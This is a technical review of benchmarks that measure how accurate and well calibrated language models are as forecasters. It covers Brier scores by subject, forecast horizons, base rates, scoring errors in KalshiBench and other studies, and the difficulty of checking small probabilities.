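The table leaves out GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 because of a probable scoring error. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The scoring most likely treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes". DeepSeek-R1 had a similar mismatch, with 84% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.32, though that combination is possible. GPT-5's and Claude's scores are all possible, but the same error could have affected some of them.

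The Resolved Market Forecasting benchmark by Li and colleagues is much larger, with 3,000 Polymarket questions, and gives models only the question. On the newer half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. The larger version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.210, and the smaller version scored 0.234.

Scores differed much more between subjects than between the Claude models. The four models scored from 0.123 to 0.166 on weather and from 0.195 to 0.208 on sports. However, half of the questions were in the "other" category, and entertainment and finance had only 14 each.

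The "newer" questions resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards, but at least 480 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 newer questions resolved before its stated cutoff of January 2026. It didn't obviously benefit, since it was no more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. There is clearer evidence of memorization in heavily traded markets. All four Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded third of older questions than on the least traded third, but they did worse on the most heavily traded third of newer questions. Zhang and Stadie's model would predict this pattern if prominent outcomes were easier to memorize.

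Lu gave twelve models summaries of up to 30 news articles per question, then took the median of five forecasts from each model. The main set has 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, and a later set has 130 from October to December. These are the Brier scores for two of the stronger models:

| Subject | Questions (main, later) | o3, main | o3, later | GPT-4.1, main | GPT-4.1, later |
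|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 112, 46 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Economics | 82, 34 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.174 | 0.171 |
| Science and technology | 45, 18 | 0.149 | 0.166 | 0.208 | 0.136 |
| Sports | 32, 6 | 0.165 | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.329 |
| Healthcare | 31, 13 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.082 | 0.179 |
| Arts | 16, 6 | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Environment | 16, 7 | 0.189 | 0.192 | 0.244 | 0.177 |

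Lu collected the news for the main set afterwards, using a date filter, and collected it for the later set on the day each question opened. Overall scores were similar (0.135 and 0.138 for o3), which is weak evidence against leaks through search, although the two sets contain different questions.

Lu concludes that human experts were still far ahead of o3, but wrongly compares the experts' median Brier score across questions (0.0225) with o3's mean (0.1352). A median of 0.0225 means that the experts gave about 85% to the right answer on a typical question, but it doesn't reflect how badly they missed on the others. On the 157 questions they answered, their mean score was 0.157. That doesn't show that o3 was ahead, because its score covers all 334 questions. The experts' scores by subject, which range from 0.005 on healthcare to 0.163 on science and technology, are also medians, so they can't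 be compared with the models' scores.

### When news made forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which added news made models' forecasts worse, the first of which they call recency bias. Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025, a model without news gave a probability of 34%. With news that the index was near 6,000 and analysts were raising their targets, it gave 54%. The index stayed below 6,050. But the model had previously lacked the index's current level, and 6,050 was less than 1% away, so the revision may have been reasonable.

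The second is giving too much weight to rumors. When a model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, headlines about further increases led it to raise its probability from 12% to 42%. The tariffs didn't rise that far. Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched its answer to yes, but its answer in the full response in their appendix is still no. The forecast did get much worse, with its squared error rising from 0.01 to 0.18.

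The third, definition drift, is the most clear-cut. One question was whether applications to the MATS program, which usually open in March, would open that month. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model reinterpreted the question and cut its probability from 58% to 35%, but applications did open in March.

These are single cases chosen after the outcomes were known. Overall, news improved GPT-5's Brier score in five of the six subjects and worsened Claude 3.7's in four. Entertainment was the only subject in which both models' scores got worse.

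Newer models seem to use search better. Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and all eight had better Brier scores with search, by an average of 3.4 Brier Index points. But some agents still trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search.

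All the subject scores above come from models that developers have since replaced. The models in Resolved Market Forecasting and in the no-news half of Karkar and Chopra's test also had no access to search, so those results are a poor guide to which subjects would be hard for a current system.

### Whether any ranking of subjects repeats

The next table lists each model's best and worst subject by Brier score, excluding "other" and subjects with fewer than 20 questions.

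| Study | Model | News | Best subject | Worst subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karkar and Chopra | GPT-5 | No | Geopolitics, 0.14 | Sports, 0.28 |
| Karkar and Chopra | GPT-5 | Yes | Geopolitics, 0.13 | Entertainment, 0.27 |
| Karkar and Chopra | Claude 3.7 | No | Geopolitics, 0.12 | Finance, 0.31 |
| Karkar and Chopra | Claude 3.7 | Yes | Geopolitics, 0.15 | Finance, 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5 | No | Weather, 0.126 | Sports, 0.195 |
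| Li and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | No | Geopolitics, 0.138 | Sports, 0.205 |
| Li and colleagues | Opus 4.1 | No | Geopolitics, 0.102 | Sports, 0.205 |
| Li and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | No | Weather, 0.129 | Geopolitics, 0.229 |
| Lu, main set | o3 | Yes | Healthcare, 0.092 | Sports, 0.165 |
| Lu, main set | GPT-4.1 | Yes | Healthcare, 0.082 | Science and technology, 0.208 |

Geopolitics is often the best subject and sports the worst, but neither pattern is reliable. Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best subject and Opus 4.6's worst, although both answered the same 34 questions. About five confident mistakes would account for the whole difference between them. Sports was one of Claude 3.7's better subjects once it had news, and GPT-4.1's third best in Lu's main set.

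Lu's two question sets allow a more direct test of whether a model's subject ranking repeats, because the same models answered both sets and the subjects are defined the same way. For o3, the rank correlation between subject scores in the two sets is 0.68, below the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven subjects. GPT-4.1's ranking didn't repeat. Its correlation is −0.14, and healthcare went from its best subject to its second worst.

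The most consistent difference is between politics and economics. Eleven of Lu's twelve models scored better on politics in the main set, and ten did in the later one. Both of Karkar and Chopra's models in the table also scored better on politics, with and without news. However, Lu's models all answered the same questions, so if the political questions happened to be easy, all twelve would score better on them. For o3, the difference was 0.015 in the main set, well within the noise, and 0.068 in the later one, about 1.7 standard errors.

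Subject labels mean different things in different studies. Karkar and Chopra separate geopolitics from politics, while Lu has one category for politics and governance. Claude models did well on "weather" in Li and colleagues' test, while o3 and GPT-4.1 did badly on "environment" in Lu's main set. In an early set of ForecastBench questions described in *Pitfalls*, 52% were labeled security and defense, and 96% of those followed two templates about counts of violent events in a conflict database. A security score on that set would mostly measure how well a model predicts whether those counts will rise.

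Refusals can also distort a subject's score. The two DeepSeek models Lu tested did not answer nine questions about China and Taiwan, and in Wang and colleagues' test GPT-6 Astra declined some questions, mostly political ones. If the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest, the subject's score would change without any change in forecasting skill.

### Hard subjects and miscalibrated subjects

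A forecaster can have a high Brier score on a subject just because it is hard to predict. Suppose half of a set of sports questions resolve yes and a forecaster with no useful information gives each one 50%. The Brier score is 0.25, but the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is zero. Now suppose 10% of a set of weather questions resolve yes and the forecaster gives each one 25%. The Brier score is 0.1125 and the reliability term is 0.0225. The forecaster's Brier score on weather is less than half its score on sports, but only its weather probabilities need correcting.

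Base rates could easily explain the real results too. If 15% of Li and colleagues' weather questions resolved yes, a forecaster who always said 15% would get a Brier score of 0.128, about as good as three of the four Claude models. If 21 of Karkar and Chopra's 25 geopolitical questions resolved no, always answering no would be right 84% of the time, and always saying 16% would score 0.134. Neither study gives base rates by subject, so it's impossible to tell how much of the apparent skill is real.

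Of the three backtests, only Karkar and Chopra's measures calibration within subjects, and its samples are too small to do so reliably. With 25 questions and bins ten points wide, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance. GPT-5's values without news, from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sports, could mostly be noise. Claude 3.7's values of 0.31 on finance and 0.33 on sports are harder to attribute to chance, but its value for sports fell to 0.19 when the model was given news. Other studies have even fewer questions per category, with as few as one to four in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

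Li and colleagues report reliability terms only for Claude Opus, and only for all subjects combined. On newer questions, the term is 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. That gap could be the same in every subject or concentrated in one or two. Calibration was worse on older questions. Leakage could explain this, but so could chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.007 to 0.021 for newer questions and 0.016 to 0.034 for older ones), or differences between the two sets of questions.

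Lu's calibration curves also pool all subjects together. Most models were overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it forecast. When Lu asked for a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event afterwards, two Claude models became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Since the wording of the prompt can change the direction of the error, the error can't be a fixed property of the model, let alone of a subject.

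There is even less evidence for current models. Wang and colleagues' 287 questions cover nine subjects, or about 32 each. If a subject's 32 questions were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.18, which is larger than the ECE of either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 across all subjects.

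## Calibration by horizon in repeated AI forecasts

A forecaster can be well calibrated a day before an event and badly calibrated six months before it, and a single calibration curve would not show the difference. Several projects now collect AI forecasts at different times before the outcome, but almost all report how accuracy, not calibration, varies with horizon. Their results are also hard to interpret because three lengths of time can change between forecasts.

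### Three clocks

Suppose a model's training data end on April 1. On June 1 it forecasts an event that will resolve on September 1, and the latest news its search finds is from May 20. The horizon is 92 days, the training data are 61 days old, and the latest news is 12 days old.

Each of these clocks can distort calibration differently. More can happen over a long horizon, so a forecaster who is equally confident at every horizon will be overconfident far from resolution, underconfident close to it, or both. Old training data leave a model with outdated assumptions, such as how often a central bank changes rates, which could bias all its forecasts on a subject in the same direction. When a model's latest news is old, it has to forecast over a longer period than the stated horizon. In the example, the model has to allow for 104 days of unknown events, and if it treats the May 20 article as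 current, it will probably be too confident.

Models forecasting over the same horizon can have training data that ends at different times relative to the forecast date. In a FutureSearch benchmark, the forecast dates fall in late April or May 2026, while training data ended in February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in April for GPT-6 Astra and in May for Claude Opus 5. FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had seen the outcomes, but marks that model's result because the later cutoff might still be an advantage.

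If one model forecasts the same event every week, the horizon gets shorter and the training data get older by the same amount, so an improvement from one can hide a deterioration from the other. Researchers can vary the horizon alone by asking on a single day about several future dates, and the age of the news alone by withholding recent articles. The effect of the training data's age is the hardest to isolate, because models with different cutoffs usually differ in ability too.

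The evidence on decay after the training cutoff concerns accuracy rather than calibration. Yang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Dai, Teehan and Ren and by Zhu and colleagues, which found that models' forecasts became less accurate over time even when the models could retrieve news. Consistent with this, Zhang and Stadie found that four of five models did better, relative to the crowd, on the older half of their post-cutoff questions. These results don't show whether the models became overconfident or just had less relevant information. A model's forecasts could stay calibrated while becoming less accurate if the model moved them towards the base rate to account for its outdated knowledge.

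### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues' comparison of models with Kalshi prices comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that forecasts each event repeatedly. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the event's closing time, so if the first is made 16 days ahead, the next are made at eight, four, two and one days. The series ends when the gap between forecasts reaches a set minimum. For each round, a search model collects fresh news and the system records the latest prices. Every forecasting model gets the same news and prices, so differences between models don't come from their searches.

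The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, with 72,136 separate yes-or-no contracts. Nine of the 23 models and model settings had an ECE of 0.05 or less, and 18 had a lower ECE than the market. These are some of the results:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 |
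| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

These are good calibration results for the strongest models, though Yang and colleagues give no error bars for ECE, and contracts on the same event often depend on each other. The models that were better calibrated than the market still weren't profitable. Betting a dollar on each contract according to a model's forecasts returned at most 98 cents per dollar.

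The ECE figures also pool all horizons, apart from the last three hours before resolution, so opposite errors at different horizons could cancel.

Yang and colleagues plot only the Brier score by horizon. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far from resolution but less accurate close to it.

Brier scores generally fell for both as resolution approached, but a Brier score can fall while calibration gets worse. Suppose that a week ahead, a forecaster gives a 60% chance to half of a set of events and 40% to the other half, and 60% and 40% of them happen, respectively. The Brier score is 0.24 and the calibration error (the reliability term) is zero. A day ahead, the forecaster gives 80% to half the events and 20% to the other half, but 90% and 10% of them happen. The Brier score improves to 0.10, while the calibration error rises to 0.01.

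The mix of events can also change with the horizon, because only events that Prophet Arena picked up early have long-horizon forecasts. About three-quarters of the events were sports. When Yang and colleagues used a smaller set in which a quarter of the events were sports, the market's Brier score fell from 0.188 to 0.149 and GPT-5's from 0.179 to 0.128. A change in the share of sports from one horizon to the next could therefore change the curve's shape by itself. Comparing a model with the market at the same horizon is safer, since both are forecasting the same events.

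Yang and colleagues think the market is more accurate than the models near resolution because traders absorb breaking news faster. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models were given the latest prices and could have matched the market by repeating them, so they must have lost accuracy by moving away from those prices. They may have been underconfident. Among contracts that resolved yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, and Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100% even when the price did. But these contracts alone can't establish underconfidence, because they leave out the ones that resolved no, for which a lower probability was more accurate. A calibration curve for the last day before resolution would show whether the models were underconfident.

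### ForecastBench's fixed horizons

ForecastBench has a cleaner design for studying horizons. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities on the same day for eight later dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. Only the horizon changes, because the model's training data and news are the same age for all eight forecasts.

Even so, accuracy need not fall as the horizon grows. Many of the questions ask whether a number will be higher on a future date than it is now. Take a share index whose returns follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 16%. The chance that it will be higher after time $T$, in years, is

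$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.07\,\sqrt{T}}{0.16}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 52% after a week, 67% after a year and 92% after ten years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected Brier score of about 0.25 at a week and 0.08 at ten years, so the most distant forecasts would look the best.

ForecastBench's leaderboard gives one accuracy score for dataset questions, combining all the horizons that have resolved, so it doesn't show whether models are better calibrated at 7 days than at 180. The three longest horizons have no results yet. For the July 2024 round, which included the superforecasters, the three-year questions resolve in July 2027, the five-year questions in July 2029 and the ten-year questions in July 2034. One-year results exist only for systems that made their forecasts by early December 2025, and developers have replaced most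 of those systems.

### A method whose advantage grew with the horizon

In *Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for LLM-based Probabilistic Forecasting*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual approach, a model reads everything at once and states a probability. In theirs, the model sees one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each possible answer. A fixed formula then combines these judgments with a starting probability, or prior. For an answer that can be true or false independently of the others, the basic formula is

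$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(p_0) + \sum_i \ln\frac{\Pr(e_i \mid \text{true})}{\Pr(e_i \mid \text{false})}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and $e_i$ is a piece of evidence. Strong support counts as evidence that is 85% likely to appear if the answer is true and 15% likely if it is false. One such item raises a prior of 20% to 59%, and two raise it to 89%. If both items quote the same report, 59% is the right figure, so the method groups evidence by source and keeps one item from each group.

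On 60 test tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the new method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.184 to 0.088. Giving the usual approach the same prior and averaging two answers took about as much computation but reduced ECE only to 0.147. Without the prior, the new method's ECE was 0.213, worse than the usual approach.

Chen and colleagues also split the tasks by horizon. The method's advantage on a composite accuracy score grew from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 points at 60 days, with the 30-day advantage in between. Its advantage on a measure of overconfidence grew from 13.3 to 23.3 points. They conclude that the usual approach stays too confident when evidence is indirect, while their method becomes more cautious.

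That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. Chen and colleagues report only the difference in ECE between the two methods at each horizon, so it isn't clear how well calibrated either one was at 60 days. If the tasks were split evenly across horizons, each horizon would have only 20.

Many of the tasks weren't forecasts. Of the 347 tasks in the full benchmark, 190 came from tests of general question answering and web browsing, and the 60-task sample included some of these. In one, the model had to identify a cathedral from clues. Such a question has a retrieval cutoff but no future event, so "horizon" can't have its usual meaning. On the sample's forecasting tasks alone, ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.101, but Chen and colleagues don't break that result down by horizon.

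The overconfidence measure, defined as the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy across bins, is also puzzling. If the bins are weighted as in ECE, it can't be larger than ECE, but the usual approach has a reported overconfidence of 0.317 and an ECE of 0.184. Either the weights differ or the number measures something else.

### Whether models revise their forecasts

A forecaster who never updates doesn't have to be miscalibrated overall. If 30% of a set of events happen, an initial forecast of 30% for each remains calibrated for the set as a whole. The trouble shows up among questions that are still open. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, and the risk is constant. If an event hasn't happened by the middle of the year, its remaining chance is

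$$1 - \sqrt{0.7} \approx 16\%$$

If an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year and its hazard rate is constant, the chance that it will still happen before the deadline falls to about 16% if it hasn't happened by mid-year, and to about 3% if it hasn't happened with one month left. A forecast left at 30% would then be 14 points too high at mid-year and 27 points too high with one month left. Failing to update can therefore cause a calibration error that grows as the deadline approaches.

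In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether news changes models' forecasts as it changes people's. They built 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items, using new comments on the site as a sign that something had happened. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question with and without the news. Yuan and colleagues then checked whether each model's forecast rose, fell or stayed the same when the Metaculus crowd's did.

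The models matched the crowd 21–35% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three options. Of the six models, the three that DeepSeek had trained to reason did better than their ordinary counterparts.

When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model's agreement with the crowd rose to 49%. Supplying the whole sequence of news items instead of just the latest one lowered agreement to 44%.

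Part of the poor result comes from the scoring. The models chose from ten confidence levels, while even the smallest movement by the crowd counted. Yuan and colleagues also converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which 100% becomes 73%, so a model that copied the crowd exactly wouldn't have matched the converted values. They conclude that the models' revisions were too small, and the larger models did tend to answer that the forecast should not change. But they measure calibration by closeness to the crowd, which doesn't show how often the events happened.

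### FutureSim

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, tested much stronger models over a longer period. They replayed the news from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026 one day at a time, and agents could search it and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The questions, written from Al Jazeera articles, had no fixed options, so an agent had to name up to five possible answers and give each a probability. The score for each question was

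$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \sum_o (p_o - y_o)^2$$

where $p_o$ is the probability given to answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. A perfect forecast scores 1, giving no answer scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores −1.

In the first runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar. Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging both models to revise their forecasts. DeepSeek then updated almost every question and improved substantially, but Qwen's score got worse in its standard setup. The project's website, OpenForecaster, attributes this to Qwen overconfidently reinforcing its existing predictions.

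GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right on about 25% of the questions. Of its wrong final forecasts, 27.4% gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. This figure supports their conclusion only when combined with the accuracy rate, since even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes confidently wrong. Together, the two figures imply about 82 right answers in total and about 68 wrong ones given a probability of at least 50%. Even if GPT-5.5 had given all 82 right answers a probability that high, only 55% of its answers at or above 50% would have been right. It gave 23 of the 68 wrong answers a probability of at least 75%.

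To isolate the effect of the news's age, Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles after the first day. GPT-5.5's final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%, and its Brier skill score became negative. The model kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident without any new evidence. The horizon was shrinking throughout, so a model that associates an approaching deadline with greater certainty could make this mistake whenever its search fails to find recent news.

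In another experiment, GPT-5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it resolved, with no earlier forecast to revise. Its accuracy rose to 31.2%, but its Brier skill score did not improve significantly. It distributed its probabilities less well, which is weak evidence that calibration can get worse close to resolution even as accuracy improves.

Poor early forecasts can also limit how much later ones improve. When all five agents started from Qwen's poor initial forecasts, none reached a score of zero by the end, although the feedback they received on resolved questions showed negative scores. Some agents came to treat their own earlier notes as facts.

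None of these experiments reports expected calibration error (ECE). The conference abstract of *FutureSim* describes many models as having "worse calibration than a constant predictor", but the Brier skill score measures accuracy as well as calibration.

### Horizons of years

Language models have been making forecasts for only a few years, so few of their long-range forecasts have resolved. Waiting will only partly help, because a five-year test always evaluates a system that is five years old. Backtests have the same problem, because a fair test of five-year forecasts on events in 2026 requires a model with no training data from after 2021, and models from that time were much weaker. Human forecasters have a longer record, but Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year nuclear forecasts depended on declarations by only three countries.

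Good calibration at 30 days supports trusting the same system on new 30-day questions of the same kind, as long as its news is equally fresh. It doesn't support trusting its five-year probabilities, because errors too small to notice over a week can become large over years. Suppose an event has a 0.2% chance of happening in any week, and a model puts it at 0.4%. Detecting that error at two standard errors would take about 2,000 independent weekly questions. Over five years, or 260 weeks, the true chance is

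$$1 - 0.998^{260} \approx 41\%$$

while the model's weekly figure implies 65%. Long-range forecasts also depend on things that barely matter over a month, such as whether the weekly risk itself will change.

Simulated worlds could provide faster tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations develop over centuries. For future work, it proposes replaying the same starting position many times, so that researchers can compare a forecast with how often an event occurs instead of with a single outcome. It also proposes giving models new information at several points to see how they update. Such tests could reveal general faults in reasoning about long periods, but a model that is well calibrated in a game may not be well calibrated about real politics.

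Revisions to real forecasts offer another early check. A forecaster with coherent probabilities should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a model's five-year forecasts fall from an average of 40% to 30% within a year across many unrelated questions, the first forecasts were probably too high or the later ones too low. This test can expose an inconsistency years before the questions resolve, but a model that never revises its forecasts would pass it.

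## Base rates, rare events and answer formats

Most questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" resolve no. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that about 36% of Manifold markets resolve yes. One reason is that most things don't change much in a few weeks or months. Another is that Kalshi and Polymarket, as Kevin Murphy notes, often split a number into ranges and list a separate yes-or-no contract for each. If ten ranges cover every possible inflation rate, one contract resolves yes and nine resolve no.

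A forecaster who has learned to expect a certain share of events to happen can look well calibrated until the mix of questions changes. Suppose a forecaster finds encouraging evidence for 80% of the events that will happen and for 20% of those that won't. In a set where 20% of events happen, half of those with encouraging evidence happen and about 6% of the others do, so forecasts of 50% and 6% are calibrated. In a set where half the events happen, the calibrated forecasts are 80% and 20%. A forecaster who still gives 50% and 6% can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't as well as before, but is now 30 points too low when there is encouraging evidence and 14 points too low when there isn't.

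If the evidence is equally informative in both sets, the right correction is

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \text{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(b_{\text{old}})$$

where $b$ is the base rate. It adds the same amount (1.39 in the example) to the log-odds of every forecast.

Models have overestimated the share of yes outcomes in some question sets and underestimated it in others. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions. Their average forecasts were 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the share that resolved yes. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four newer models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% did, but the models' average forecasts were 66–71%. Both results are consistent with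 models adjusting too little to the base rate of each question set, but the models and questions differed too much between the studies to be sure.

In the prompt for its standard bots, Metaculus tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This assumption about base rates should help on most tournament questions, but it would hurt on a set of questions about things already changing.

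### Skill compared with the base rate

A Brier score of 0.08 is excellent if half the events happen and unremarkable if 10% do. The Brier skill score allows for this by comparing a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and anything less accurate than the constant is negative. (FutureSim uses the same name for a different measure, in which 0 means giving no answer.)

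If 10 of 100 events happen, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09. Another forecaster gives 30% to 20 of the events, six of which happen, and 5% to the other 80, four of which happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.08 and a skill score of 1 − 0.08/0.09 = 0.11. A forecaster who always says 0% is on the right side of 50% for 90 of the 100 questions but has a skill score of −0.11.

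In another set, 50 of 100 events happen, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to half of the 100 events and 30% to the other half. The Brier score is much worse, at 0.21, but the skill score is higher, at 0.16.

Fezzi's trials show how much this matters with real forecasts. Fezzi scored the same forecasts three times, each time leaving out more of the trials that had stopped for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5. The constant forecast is the completion rate among earlier trials, so it doesn't benefit from hindsight.

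| Stopped trials included | Completion rate | AUROC | Claude's Brier score | Constant's Brier score | Skill against the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.193 | 0.48 |
| Not those citing recruitment, funding or business reasons | 88% | 0.904 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.07 |
| Only those citing lack of efficacy | 94% | 0.931 | 0.089 | 0.057 | −0.56 |

Claude's discrimination hardly changed and its Brier score improved, but it went from scoring far better than the constant forecast to scoring far worse. None of the four models beat the constant forecast when the completion rate was 94%. The test is harsh because nobody told the models about the exclusions. The models also probably remembered some of the outcomes from training. But anyone who checks a system on one mix of questions and uses it on another could see the same reversal.

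### KalshiBench

Lukas Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which measures accuracy and calibration on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Overall, 40% of the questions resolved yes, but the rate was 21% for elections and 60% for companies. The prompt contained only the question and its description.

| Model | Reported ECE | Reported Brier skill score | Average confidence in its answer | Share of answers correct | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
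|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.057 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | −0.407 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | −0.437 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | −0.446 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 0.395 | −0.799 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |

Only Claude beat the base rate. Nel concludes that every model was overconfident. Because GPT-5.2 had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

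However, the ECEs and skill scores of every model except Claude are probably wrong. The prompt asked for an answer of yes or no, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 questions but gave only one number below 50%. It was evidently stating confidence in its own answer, so a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance of yes. If its numbers are read that way, the published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of the reported 0.433. Always stating the base rate would score 0.24.

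The three Chinese models seem to have mixed the two readings. DeepSeek, for instance, answered no 204 times but gave only 42 numbers below 50%. Claude nearly always followed the instruction, which may be the main reason it was the only model to beat the base rate.

Average confidence and the error rates, which don't depend on how a model read the instruction, still show overconfidence. Claude's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 5 percentage points and Qwen's by 16. Answers given with more than 90% confidence should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but all five models were wrong more often than that.

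GPT-5.2 also leaned heavily towards no. It was right on 85% of the questions that resolved no and 36% of those that resolved yes. If half the questions had resolved each way, its accuracy would have fallen from 65% to about 60%.

### Why other studies find too much caution

Alur and colleagues found their system's forecasts too cautious, so they push them away from 50%. Yang and colleagues found models less confident than the market about events that went on to happen. KalshiBench reports overconfidence instead. The studies differ in several ways, but some explanations for their conflicting results have better support than others.

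A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on how researchers extract its probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* reports that Llama 3.3 had an ECE of 0.119 when it stated a probability and 0.265 when researchers used the probability it assigned internally to an answer being true. Its AUROC was almost identical, at 0.655 and 0.656, so only the calibration changed. All three models in the study had ECEs of 0.10–0.12 for stated probabilities, compared with 0.055 for the human baseline. These models were mostly older and smaller than those tested on KalshiBench, which is another reason to doubt the ECEs of 0.28–0.40 reported there.

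The wording of the prompt can even reverse the error, as when Lu's request for a film script made two Claude models underconfident.

A lean towards yes or no can also look like overconfidence or underconfidence. If events given 80% happen 70% of the time and events given 20% happen 10% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident about likely events and underconfident about unlikely ones, but both errors come from a ten-point lean towards yes. Yang and colleagues' comparison covers only events that happened, and for those events a lean towards no would look like caution.

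The evidence that search explains the difference is weaker. Alur and colleagues' system used search and KalshiBench's models did not, but in Karkar and Chopra's test, adding news improved GPT-5's ECE in three subjects and worsened it in three. Alur and colleagues' system also averages several forecasts, which by itself makes the result more cautious.

KalshiBench can't isolate the effect of reasoning effort because Nel didn't run GPT-5.2 at a lower setting. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) varied the effort of a single model, GPT-5.4, on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary search-and-reason agent had markedly worse Brier scores at low effort. This is evidence that reasoning helps accuracy, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps calibration.

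### Telling 1% from 3%

Small probabilities are the hardest to check. Suppose a system gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events. About three will happen if the forecast is right, and about nine if the true chance is 3%. An evaluator who rejects the 1% figure when seven or more happen will reject a correct forecast about 3% of the time and detect the threefold error about 80% of the time. With 100 events, the expected counts are one and three, a difference that is easily lost in random variation.

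A study needs about 770 events in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 3%. Lu describes models as decently calibrated for forecasts below 10%, but only some of the 334 questions had forecasts that low, which is too few to tell whether a 1% forecast should have been 3%.

The Brier score barely registers this error. Saying 1% when the true chance is 3% costs 0.02² = 0.0004 on average. The log score is more sensitive. On Metaculus's scale, someone who says 1% loses this many points to someone who says 3% if the event happens:

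$$100 \times \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} \approx 110$$

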